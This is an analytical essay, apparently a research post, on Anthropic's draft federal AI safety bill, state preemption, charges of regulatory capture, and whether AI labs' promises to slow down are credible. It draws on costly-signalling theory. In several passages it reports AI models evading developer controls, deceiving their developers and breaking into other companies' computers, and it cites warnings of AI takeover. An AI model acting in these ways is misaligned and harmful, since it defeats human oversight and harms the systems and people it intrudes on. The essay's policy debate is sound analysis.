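Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the government could stop a dangerous model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge in Washington to order it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft barred every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. An order would require a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would review each lab and report any such risk to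 Commerce within 72 hours. The labs could pay these evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

The draft would also have overridden state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and critical incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Critics said the draft would cancel parts of SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

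People who want AI regulated disagreed about Anthropic's draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. The blogger thezvi was much harsher in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He complained that the break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the draft's harm thresholds, and he thought Anthropic had put its business interests first.

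In three places the draft does depart from what a disinterested worrier would want, and each time in Anthropic's favour.

- **The harm threshold.** Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the figures came straight from California law. They did, but SB 53 is a transparency law, in which they help to define the risks a developer must plan for and disclose. It is one thing to make a company write about dangers of that size and another to forbid the government to stop anything smaller.
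- **The judge.** After the forced suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic knew what it costs when officials can act alone. It had decent reasons to want a court involved as well. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and Amodei's June essay asks for protection against political favouritism. thezvi agrees that officials could abuse the power but thinks a dangerous model should come down first and the argument in court should follow.
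- **The missing risk.** Anthropic's June framework named four risks, and the fourth was the automation of AI research. The draft's grounds for stopping a model include only the other three. Cimino explained that some of the ideas in the pacing essay were too new to put into legislative language. But Anthropic had named this risk in June, and by September Amodei was describing it as one of the two developments that had changed his mind. It is also the risk whose regulation would interfere most directly with how Anthropic builds its models.

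All this is evidence of self-interest, but of a different kind from the one Sacks describes. He says Anthropic wants heavy rules that its rivals cannot afford, but the faults in the draft make the rules lighter for every large lab, including Anthropic's main competitors. Almost any industry lobbies this way when it expects regulation. This will disappoint anyone who hoped Anthropic would ask Congress for what its chief executive asks for in essays, but it gives little support to the idea that the company frightens people to shut out competitors.

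The absence of protection from lawsuits also counts in Anthropic's favour. Firms that capture a regulator often want a rule that a company cannot be sued if it has met the official standard, and such a rule would be valuable to a company with Anthropic's legal exposure. Cimino says the draft left state common law on liability in place, and InfoCom reports that under the November proposal companies would remain liable for the harm they cause even if they had followed all the new rules.

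### From ceiling to floor

Anthropic's position on state AI law has changed more than once. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* quotes his objection that the plan would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". A year later Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes another sentence from that June alongside the draft law Anthropic proposed in October: "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate".

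The two are compatible if the draft was a strong federal law. Anthropic itself seems to have doubted this, because within days Cimino promised to revise the preemption language. On 30 November Amodei proposed that federal law set a minimum and leave states free to go further. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads him as opposing broad preemption altogether.

Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic wrote one version for the public and another for congressional staff, and trusts the second as a guide to what the company wants. This reading has some merit, since people usually take more care over a bill than over an essay. But a bill meant for a divided Congress also reflects what its drafters think can pass. Cimino says some members were reluctant to vote for any AI law that left the states unconstrained. The White House shared that view. Sacks complains of "50 different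 state regulatory regimes" in AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (March 2026). The October draft therefore gave Sacks some of what he wanted on preemption.

The FRONTIER Act, which thezvi and Bullock prefer, contained a similar clause. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a section of the act that would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the same three areas: risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A preemption clause alone therefore does not distinguish Anthropic's bill from one written by legislators with no AI company to protect.

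Amodei's later position is less impressive given what happened between October and the end of November. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, called for "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. Amodei took the same position eleven days later. He may have been returning to a view he had held since 2025, or he may have been adjusting to the views of the people who would write the law. By then he risked nothing by agreeing with them. The text of Anthropic's next bill will be better evidence than the essay.

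### Who would pay

Anthropic's June framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the arithmetic used in training. It would also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as covering "only the largest AI developers". The November proposal likewise applies only at or near the frontier.

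This refutes the simplest version of the regulatory capture charge. A start-up that builds products on other companies' models would have no obligations. A small company that gave away a very large model would also have none, as long as it stayed below both financial thresholds, which answers part of LeCun's complaint. The obligations would fall on Anthropic and the handful of competitors it worries about most.

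Tech Trenches makes a better version of the argument, in which the rules hurt a company trying to reach the frontier. Such a company would cross the $1 billion spending line before it had much revenue, and would then have to pay for government tests and embedded evaluators with far less money than Anthropic has. That burden is real, but it probably wouldn't keep the company out. Compliance costs of $50 million would add 5% to a $1 billion research budget, and anyone who can raise $1 billion can probably raise another $50 million.

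Time may matter more to the labs than money. Amodei wants Congress to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable new model to help build later ones. Who gains depends on which models the wait covers. If it applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, it binds the leader and lets everyone else catch up. If it applies to every model above a fixed level, challengers must wait too, and the gaps between labs tend to stay as they are. A company that expected to lead and wanted to capture the regulator would ask for the second version. Freedom Bunker reproduces a post by an X user who suspects the opposite, that Anthropic has fallen behind and wants the law to make its competitors wait. The two accusations cannot both be true at the same time, although Anthropic could move from leading to trailing, or the reverse, within a few months.

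State law complicates the charge further. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that inconsistent state requirements burden small businesses most. If he is right, the October draft, the one most critics considered self-serving, was better for small firms because it set a single national standard, while Amodei's floor favours companies with large legal departments.

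Not all the large firms act as if they expect to gain from regulation. Mark Zuckerberg answered the September essay by telling the labs to police themselves without a cartel, though Meta should want regulation if it protects incumbents. thezvi notes that Meta put $65 million into this year's elections, which he describes as anti-regulation money, and later withdrew $25 million of it. Anthropic also puts money into politics, and Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

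The rules alone would be a poor way to shut out competition, because they would not apply to Chinese developers, whose open models run at as little as a thirtieth of the price, according to Freedom Bunker. But Amodei also wants to cut off China's remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Together, his proposals would hinder Anthropic's foreign rivals far more than its American ones. He has strategic reasons for wanting that, but Anthropic would benefit commercially whatever his reasons.

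Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, extends the charge to the inspectors, claiming that Amodei's regulation would rely on institutions controlled by Anthropic, its investors and their friends. That is a strong claim, and the piece relies heavily on insinuation about personal ties. But it is reasonable to worry about the inspectors' independence, because the field of AI safety is small, its members know one another, and a lab that picks and pays its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Cimino concedes that Anthropic has yet to work out how to prevent this "evaluator shopping". The November text partly addresses the objection by giving the mandatory tests to government agencies or to third parties they license.

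### Harm that AI already does

People who study discrimination, surveillance and fraud have long complained that fear of extinction draws attention away from their subjects. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors argued that the 2023 open letter did this by dwelling on imaginary dangers and ignoring the harm companies were already doing to people. On this account, labs benefit because regulators busy with hypothetical superintelligence will not ask about scams or stolen training data.

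Anthropic's draft gives the complaint some support. Mother Jones points out that AI-powered fraud would not have been grounds for blocking a model, however many people lost their savings, because it is not one of the three listed risks. The reply is that a law about catastrophes need not cover every harm. Anthropic's June framework would leave consumer protection and child safety to the states, and Cimino says the draft let states continue protecting children. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, wants much the same division. He would have the states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and the federal government handle catastrophic risks.

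The charge also implies that concern about present harm should fall as talk of catastrophe rises. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on the public in survey experiments published in 2025. People who read headlines about AI as an existential threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harm. Politics in 2026 fits this result. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice, and many candidates promised action on data centres and surveillance. Legislators' time is more limited than voters' concern, so one bill may still displace another. But this charge is the weakest of the four as an account of motive, because a company hoping to avoid attention would not tell Congress that its industry might kill people.

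### A delay with another cause

A lab may also slow down because it has to. It may lack computing power, as some suspected when Anthropic held back Mythos, or its next model may be late. The lab then loses nothing by calling the delay a safety measure, and it earns some praise. Anthropic moved a training run from November to January, and an X user quoted by Freedom Bunker says the company missed its schedule and rebranded the delay as "heroic moral restraint".

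Part of that story is wrong. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, before the original start date, and said it had chosen to delay to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. So the company did not miss a deadline and then invent a reason. Giving a false reason there could also expose it to lawsuits from investors. Even Tech Trenches accepts on these grounds that Anthropic moved something.

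But managers often know in October that they will not be ready in November. A company can have two reasons for a delay and disclose only the one that sounds better, and an investor would struggle to prove that security was not one of them. In November, after the prospectus, Amodei also cited better alignment as a reason for the delay, and he said that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

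The charge can at least be checked. If Anthropic was short of computing power, the chips it had set aside for the new model would have been used for something else in November, such as serving customers. If it wanted more time for safety work, the chips would have been idle or running security and alignment work, and staff would have moved to that work too. Amodei says dozens of technical employees have already done so and that more than 100 will follow. The embedded evaluators can find out whether the staff moved and how the chips were used.

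## The case that the labs mean it but will not slow down enough

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he addressed why the labs' staff would keep building AI if they truly believe it could kill everyone. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger*, have not absorbed how much is at stake. People at Anthropic have, but they are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no one else will act responsibly. Samuel Marks, who still works on safety research at Anthropic, gives a similar explanation in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All by the End of the Decade'* (2026). He says the labs keep building AI because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible developers.

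Critics who share the fear mostly accept this account, and it makes them angrier than they would be if the labs were inventing the danger to sell software. That would be dishonest advertising, but labs that believe in the danger and carry on are exposing the public to a risk they themselves consider intolerable.

### How much delay would be enough

Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the November plan a step in the right direction but disagrees about what it would take to make the risks that small. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI does much of the research. He thinks it will take many years of slower development, and America's lead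 over China is much shorter. He concludes that a very small risk probably requires an international agreement.

Lifland also used his group's forecasting model to estimate how long Amodei's measures would delay AI progress. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new AI model to help build later ones. In the forecast, this wait postpones the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively, if developers kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this. The wait presumably has a larger effect because it applies to each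 new AI model, whereas researchers can keep improving their methods while a single training run is on hold.

These figures are medians of wide ranges from people who expect AI to advance very quickly. But they help explain a disagreement that might otherwise look like bad faith. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring the delay against his rivals' progress, while Lifland is measuring it against how soon AI could become dangerous. A delay can therefore set a company back considerably and still do almost nothing to protect the public.

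How much time is enough depends on how hard alignment is. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, says Amodei has to believe that competence and moderate caution can make AI acceptably safe, since nothing else would justify his strategy. If that belief is right, an extra year of careful work could make a large difference. If alignment needs a scientific advance that nobody has made, a well-run lab with an extra year may still fail. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment researcher who backed Coxon's warning, wrote in the same post that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one. He considers the risk from present models low, so his statement doesn't show that Anthropic should already have stopped. But it supports Lifland's view that a year or two may not be enough.

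The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit led by Malo Bourgon, wants much more than a slowdown. In 2025 its researchers drafted an international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Lifland cites the draft as one of the deals worth negotiating. In the institute's view, pacing has the wrong aim because it only slows progress towards a system that nobody should build until they know how to control it.

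Representative Ro Khanna made a simpler version of the complaint in September, when he said Amodei's plan "doesn't go nearly far enough" and asked for a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* had criticised an earlier essay by Amodei, which favoured transparency rules first and binding rules later. The article pointed out that California's modest transparency law passed almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, while Amodei thought binding rules might be necessary within a year.

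Amodei has since moved a long way towards these critics. By June he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, and by November he wanted a legal speed limit on self-improvement. This counts against the idea that he settled on a comfortable position. But AI has also advanced, so his stronger proposals may fall even further short of what the danger requires than his earlier ones did. According to thezvi's *AI #194*, Paul Christiano reacted to METR's November report by warning of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", which is less time than it takes to write and enforce a law.

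### How the race to the top is meant to work

Anthropic's main answer to the charge that it joined a dangerous race is that it changes how other developers behave. Amodei says the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, not building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

For example, he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. If a few say they came because it publishes detailed reports on the risks of its models, he says, rival companies almost always become much more interested in publishing their own. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and a better-informed public can demand more of every lab.

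The recruiting story is Amodei's own account, and thezvi sees a possible flaw in it. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has reason to praise the company's values, so its rivals may overestimate how many people they are losing over those values. That hardly matters if the rivals adopt something useful. A larger limitation is that competition for recruits favours practices that researchers enjoy working under. Most would like their employer to publish more safety research, but fewer would choose a lab because it had stopped training new models, since working on the newest models is part of the job's attraction. Marks says many developers "desperately want to slow down", so some might choose such a lab, but competition for recruits should encourage long delays less than almost any other practice.

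Amodei concedes that the strategy has a drawback. It works better for the company in the lead, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic wants to be near the front for the sake of its influence, and its presence there also speeds up AI development.

Anthropic could perhaps settle for not leading. In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. That is in tension with Anthropic's remark after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the remark in a list, reprinted by thezvi, of conduct he found hard to square with Anthropic's mission. Amodei agreed in his reply that some of the items could have been handled better, and thezvi reads him as including this one. But Amodei also said that the forces behind the race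 to the top are "hugely more effective" at the frontier. If a lab in second place has most of the leader's influence, Anthropic could let a rival lead and do less to speed up the field, but if it has hardly any, the strategy commits Anthropic to racing.

### Whether the example spreads caution or speed

A safety-minded company that enters the race still adds to the competition by hiring researchers, buying chips, attracting investors and giving the other labs another rival to beat. thezvi argues that its example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to race to the top. He thinks Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate", so he considers this a bad tradeoff in which the labs would end up with somewhat better practices but less time to use them.

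The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira adds that a careful company can make building AI look respectable. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes him as granting that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried, but saying that if even they are building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". By this argument, a sincere lab might do more harm than a cynical one, because regulators and talented graduates are more likely to trust it.

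The small gaps between labs give Anthropic a partial answer. If its rivals are only a few months behind, the frontier would be only a few months further back without Anthropic's latest model, so the company's direct effect on speed is modest. But those rivals have spent years competing with Anthropic for money and staff, and nobody knows how fast they would have moved without it. The small gaps also become less reassuring once AI speeds up AI research, because a lead could then feed on itself and grow well beyond a few months. METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026) notes that Amodei called for the industry to slow down while METR's review was under way.

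The two effects are difficult to separate because a lab can copy Anthropic's evaluations and match its spending in the same year. The most useful cases would be those in which Anthropic adopted a new safeguard without launching a model, or launched a model without a new safeguard. The first would show whether rivals adopt the safeguard, and the second whether they bring forward their own launches. One could also compare how rivals respond to Anthropic's launches and to those of a lab that nobody considers cautious. If rivals speed up equally after both, Anthropic's reputation for caution adds nothing to the race, although its models still do.

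The clearest case of labs copying each other is the use of embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators in September, OpenAI followed, and the White House accord then encouraged similar steps across the industry. The timing strongly suggests that Anthropic's commitment influenced the others. However, thezvi reports that neither lab has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

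Pledges to stop development have also spread among the labs. Sanders (2026), in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safety procedures could not keep up with its models. He also quotes 2025 promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reached a critical level of risk without adequate safeguards. This looks like a race to the top, but governments also contributed. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks with limits of this kind. By the time Sanders asked the three companies to keep their promises, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally.

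Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, has evidence on both sides. OpenAI now leads in risk assessment because of a broader set of tests and more outside testing, and Meta has climbed from sixth place to fourth. Amodei would hope for results like these. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so some companies can evidently ignore the example. Companies have also loosened their limits on military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 all four gradually dropped those bans and sought defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral already did. Anthropic moved with its competitors on the general question, though it kept some restrictions and is in a legal dispute with the government over them.

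Rivals do copy Anthropic, most clearly in testing, disclosure and promises. There is no comparable case yet of a lab delaying a model because Anthropic delayed one, though rivals have had little time to respond to Amodei's essay on the postponed training run, which appeared only on 30 November. A lab could let in evaluators, publish its risks and keep accelerating, and it would match most of what the race to the top has achieved so far while doing almost none of what Lifland is asking for.

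### Warnings beside a share sale

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signatories. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". They also accused the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules.

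One signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but in private are "pedal to the metal" on self-improvement and boast of it to investors. The charge of secrecy is unfair, because the boast is in the prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next. Amodei would reply that he objects only to full self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, and that Anthropic does something much more limited. The distinction is real, but a company would reach full self-improvement by extending the limited version, and Anthropic tells investors that extending it is an advantage.

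The signatures are weaker evidence than the names suggest. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, but also Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival lab xAI. Mint notes that the campaign united people who want AI to slow down with people who want it to speed up. Both groups think Anthropic does not deserve its reputation, but they would give it opposite advice. Anthropic could also be "not a safe AI company" and still be safer than the others. thezvi thinks it can be the best of the available labs and still fall short of what the situation requires.

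Senator Elizabeth Warren had raised a similar contradiction three weeks earlier. In a letter to Amodei, quoted in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'*, she wrote that Anthropic was disclosing "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while preparing to sell shares. She argued that the new capital would probably "catapult" development of the technology Amodei wanted to slow. Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026) adds that she asked for answers to ten questions by 3 November and worried about ordinary savers, because index funds holding their retirement money would have to buy the shares at whatever price the market set.

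Anthropic had to disclose serious risks to sell shares, so the warning in the prospectus is not hypocritical in itself. Warren's point about capital is harder to answer. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion and could spend some of it on safety, but investors paid for growth. Savage Minds' *Anthropic's IPO* argues that the company's spending commitments will make any pause more difficult. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it, so it must pay more than $400 billion whether or not it has a new model to sell. It could use the chips for safety research or to serve customers with older models, but a long halt would still threaten the revenue that pays for them, and that could affect Amodei's decisions even if his beliefs stayed the same.

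### Why Anthropic says it carries on

Anthropic defends building the technology it fears on the grounds that somebody will build powerful AI regardless. In a passage quoted by the forum user kouteiheika, the company calls its position "a calculated bet" that it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. Anthropic has also long argued that safety researchers need the strongest models to work on. For example, in Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, Hubinger describes training a version of Claude to deceive people in order to learn whether standard methods could remove the deception.

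On this account, if Anthropic stopped alone, it would give up its influence and its research and gain the world very little time. Fudan University's summary of the company's June publication *When AI builds itself* makes the same point about any single lab. A useful pause would have to bind well-resourced labs in several countries, including the United States and China, and each lab would need a way to verify that the others had stopped.

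Amodei gives three reasons in the November essay for calling a pause infeasible and undesirable: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He also promises that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The argument that others would build it anyway is a good reason for one lab not to stop alone. It is a weaker reason to keep racing, because every lab can make the same argument about the others, and each makes it truer by continuing. Coxon thought that attempting to solve alignment at speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He was optimistic about coordination, and said the Hugging Face attack had made agreements among American labs more viable. Lab leaders increasingly want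 others to help them slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who urge governments and rivals to impose a restraint they feel unable to adopt alone.

Competition with China is a stronger objection to a pause, and Lifland takes it seriously. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and kept racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. The plan is risky because, on Amodei's estimate of the American lead, six months of failed negotiation could use up half or all of it. Amodei avoids that risk, but he is betting that the lead will provide enough time to make AI safe.

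The races with rival labs and with China are not arguments against a pause that everyone joins. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Anthropic sounded open to something like this in June, when it called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" across countries, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. In November Amodei called pausing undesirable without saying whether he meant a pause by America alone. If he would oppose even a universal pause, his reasons for building would be AI's benefits and his belief that it can be made safe, not competition, and his dispute with Lifland would be about those reasons.

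### What would make Anthropic stop

The promise to stop depends on Anthropic coming to believe that AI cannot be built safely. Very little could establish that, because engineers could fail for decades at something that is possible. If a model deceives its developers, they can conclude that they need a better method, or stronger controls if it breaks into other companies' computers, as Claude models did. Even Hubinger's admission that nobody at Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence is compatible with the belief that one can be found.

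A stricter promise would commit Anthropic not to train a more capable model until it had good evidence that it could make that model safe. Anthropic would then have to wait if it didn't know how to align the model, whereas the promise Amodei actually made lets it keep building while it looks for a way. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe AI is possible or why he expects to notice if it isn't.

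Amodei also does not say who would decide whether Anthropic should stop. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, Anthropic itself wrote in a June publication that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. His promise specifies none of these. Anthropic's founders gave a say over its board to a group of outside experts with limited financial interest in the company. That group could act as judge, but the promise doesn't mention it, which leaves the decision to the people who would lose the most if Anthropic stopped.

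Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and there has already been a small dispute over whether that threshold has been crossed. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' November report and wrote that it seemed to have been crossed already. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to the report the day it appeared. He agreed with many of its conclusions and said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. The decision was still Anthropic's, even though an outsider had a written standard and unusually good evidence. If a promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, outsiders have much less basis for saying it has been broken.

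An easier test is due in January. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay to its next training run if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. This decision concerns one model and a few months' work, so the company could say in advance what progress would satisfy it and let the embedded evaluators report whether it made that progress.

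## How a credible promise differs from a cheap one

Amodei gave up nothing by promising that Anthropic would extend its training delay if security and alignment work fell short. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades when to believe such promises, mostly by looking at job applicants and military threats. Their results help show how much a lab's statements and delays can prove.

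### When words alone are informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a woman called Sally who applies to a company with two openings, one demanding and one easy. Sally knows how able she is, but the company doesn't. Suppose she would be bored in the easy job if she is able, and miserable in the demanding one if she isn't. She then has no reason to lie, so the company can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the company will learn nothing from the claim.

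Sincere and insincere labs both want lawmakers and recruits to believe them when they say they take the danger seriously. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes (Wolitzky, 2024), shows more generally that if a speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is, cheap talk conveys no information once everyone acts in their own interest and expects others to do the same.

When a lab says how dangerous a particular model is, it has reasons to avoid causing either too little alarm or too much. With too little, people may blame the lab for hiding a risk, and with too much, the government may ban the product. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses partial conflicts of interest like this one. In its model, the speaker knows a number and wants the listener to believe a somewhat different one. A vague claim can be credible, but a precise one can't, because the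 listener would correct for the exaggeration and the speaker would exaggerate more to make up for it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that danger runs from 0 to 100, every value is equally likely beforehand, and the lab wants the public to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. The public can then trust the lab to say whether the danger is above or below 30. If the lab says "below", the public's best guess is 15, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the best guess is 65. If the true figure is 20, the lab wants the public to believe 30. It truthfully says "below" because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, and saying "above" would exaggerate the danger by much more than it wants. If the lab wanted to overstate the danger by 25 points or more, the public could not trust even this rough answer.

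The model assumes that the public knows which way the speaker is biased and by how much. With AI, people disagree about the direction. Critics of hype think the labs overstate the danger, while Jacob Coxon said that executives tone down their language in the press. A lawmaker who doesn't know which is true learns less from the labs' statements than the model suggests. *Cheap Talk* (2018), an entry in an economics dictionary, lists remedies for biased advice, including consulting more experts and writing a contract with the adviser. Lawmakers can do something similar by listening to outside evaluators and making labs legally liable for what they say.

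### Paying now and paying later

Michael Spence shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for showing how people can use an expensive act to prove what their word alone can't. Econlib's *Michael Spence* explains his best-known example, in which productive workers get a formal education partly to show employers that they are productive.

Sally could do the same. In Farrell and Rabin's figures, getting the demanding job instead of the easy one is worth two units to an able Sally but only one to a less able Sally, who also gets something out of the easy job. Suppose the company gives the demanding job only to people with a degree, and a degree costs 1.5 units of money and effort. An able Sally would gain by getting one, and a less able Sally would lose. In Spence's usual version, the degree costs the less able more because studying is harder for them. In both versions, even an expensive signal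 works only if it is a bad bargain for anyone who would use it to deceive.

Political scientists have studied the same problem in threats and promises between states. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to make them credible. A leader can sink costs by paying in advance, for example to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters at home will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

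Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. Spending money upfront can reveal what a leader wants, but it gives the leader no new reason to follow through, because the money is gone either way. Tying one's hands does give a reason, because it increases the penalty for breaking the promise. It also places little burden on honest leaders, since a leader who keeps the promise never incurs the penalty.

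Anthropic cannot recover the time it lost by delaying training for six weeks, so the delay may be evidence of what Amodei wanted in the autumn of 2026, but it does little to stop him from hurrying the next model. His promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible is an attempt to limit his own future choices. It can work only if somebody would recognise a breach and penalise Anthropic for it, and the promise includes no test that an outsider could apply. The penalty may also be small, since Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause unilaterally and still held the largest initial public offering on record.

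### OpenAI and Anthropic in *Decoding Intentions*

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in a paper for policymakers who need to judge what governments and companies intend to do with the technology. *Decoding Intentions*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will harm the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if they back down. That definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs less well, because the sender bears sunk costs whether or not they back down.

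*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* sets out four kinds of costly signal in international politics, which can also be applied to AI labs. The first two come from Fearon. A lab ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing its models, and sinks costs when it builds expensive testing facilities. Installment costs are incurred over time, as when a developer submits to continuing verification of its systems or accounts for how it uses its chips. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the sender can recover them later. For example, a lab might spend more to build a model whose workings people can interpret, then earn the money back because customers prefer it.

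The paper then compares two attempts by AI companies to show that they were responsible. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and how the developer tested for them. Researchers who wanted to understand those risks received it well. But the paper judges it less effective as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the effects of ChatGPT's release four months earlier overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a low-key "research preview", and it ran on a model that other customers already used. But its success alarmed competitors and set off the kind of race OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. Google, for example, created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

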